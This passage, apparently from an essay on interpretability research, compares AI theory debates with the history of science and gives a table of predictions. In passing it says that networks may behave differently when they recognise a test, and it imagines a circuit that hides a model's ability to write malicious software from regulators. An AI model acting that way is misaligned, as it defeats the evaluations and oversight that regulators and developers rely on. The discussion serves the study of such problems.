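All sides appeal to history. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped to inspire it. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, so pragmatists can claim more than a century of useful engines with no adequate theory. But Carnot's work led to something that tinkering could not provide, a limit on every possible engine. The largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

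1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between boiling water at 373 kelvin and a room at 293 kelvin, that is about 21%, however well anyone builds the engine. Garg and colleagues' lower bound on dimensions is a result of the same type, since it rules out all linear methods at once.

The history of aviation supports both sides. Biderman and colleagues describe how the Wright brothers measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel and compiled tables before a full theory existed. The brothers flew without that theory, but they also did more than build aeroplanes and see which stayed up. Testing a small wing in a wind tunnel is much like using a proxy task.

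Ignaz Semmelweis's experience is a warning to pragmatists. In 1847 he sharply reduced deaths in a Vienna maternity clinic by making doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, but many doctors rejected the practice, partly because he could not explain convincingly why it worked. Theorists can learn from Lord Kelvin's mistake about the age of the Sun. He reasoned carefully, but because he did not know about nuclear energy, he calculated that the Sun was only some tens of millions of years old, far too young to fit what geologists and biologists had found.

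Biderman and colleagues' favourite example is Darwin's moth. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the bottom of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that a moth with a tongue that long must exist. Nobody found it for more than four decades. The example supports making predictions before looking, as Shai and colleagues did with their fractal. It is weak support for using mathematics, since Darwin used none, and confirming his prediction took longer than most AI researchers think they have.

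These comparisons cannot show how often technologies eventually acquire a theory, because people remember the ones that did. *thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026) notes that physicists usually found special cases before the underlying laws, whereas in deep learning the basic rules are already known. Researchers lack a higher-level description, and the history of the search for basic laws may be a poor guide to finding one. Neural networks can also behave differently when they recognise a test, which steam engines could not.

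### What the next few years could show

Simon and colleagues expect answers to their ten open questions within a decade. Most others in the dispute give no dates, but their arguments lead to different predictions about what researchers should see soon.

| Position | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning mechanics | Someone derives a feature of a full language model from its data and training before anyone looks for it | Derivations stay confined to word vectors and small networks |
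| Studying training | Developers forecast biases or abilities from early in a training run | Forecasts keep working only for average error |
| Clearer concepts | Better definitions of belief or deception lead to detectors that work on new cases | Detectors improve just as fast without them |
| Pragmatism | Probes and steering keep exposing problems in new models | They stop working, and nobody can tell when or why |
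| Full understanding | Explanations of a small language model begin to pass the strictest tests | Scores on those tests stay at zero |
| No mechanisms to find | Accounts of circuits keep failing on unusual inputs | An account correctly predicts a model's rare failures |
| Looking first | Exploration turns up structures that survive later controls | Most of its findings also appear in untrained networks |

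Several of these outcomes could happen together. The most informative would be an explanation of a circuit that predicted a rare failure in a large model, because Hendrycks and Hiscott expect explanations to miss such failures. Continued success with steering would be much less informative, since almost everyone in the dispute expects some.

### Cheaper proofs and missing definitions

AI systems can now prove hard theorems, and programs such as Lean can check the proofs. This should help wherever the mathematics was the obstacle. For example, He and colleagues proved much of their account of addition networks for neurons that square their input, but the trained network they wanted to explain used ReLUs. Someone may now be able to extend those proofs to ReLUs quickly.

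Better provers would make less difference to other problems. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why many small errors cancel, in which case no prover could find a short proof. Researchers would also have to measure, rather than prove, whether real sparse autoencoders meet the conditions of Nelson and colleagues' theorem.

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in measurement and definitions. *thoughts on learning mechanics* uses an example from physics to show how much definitions can matter. Lorentz and Poincaré already had much of the mathematics of special relativity, but Einstein saw that it described space and time, not the effects of moving through an invisible medium. A program that could prove every consequence of Lorentz's equations would not necessarily have suggested that interpretation.

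Proofs that take little effort could still improve definitions by exposing bad ones early. Sutter and colleagues' theorem exposed one by showing what follows when a definition puts no limit on the translation. With a good prover, researchers could look for such consequences before building methods on a definition.

Researchers would still have to recognise when one of a definition's consequences is wrong. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that each hide information the model has. One conceals from regulators that the model can write malicious software, one withholds the home addresses of public figures, and one declines to diagnose a user with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A definition of deception as "withholding information" covers all three, and a prover could confirm this, but developers would want to remove only the first.
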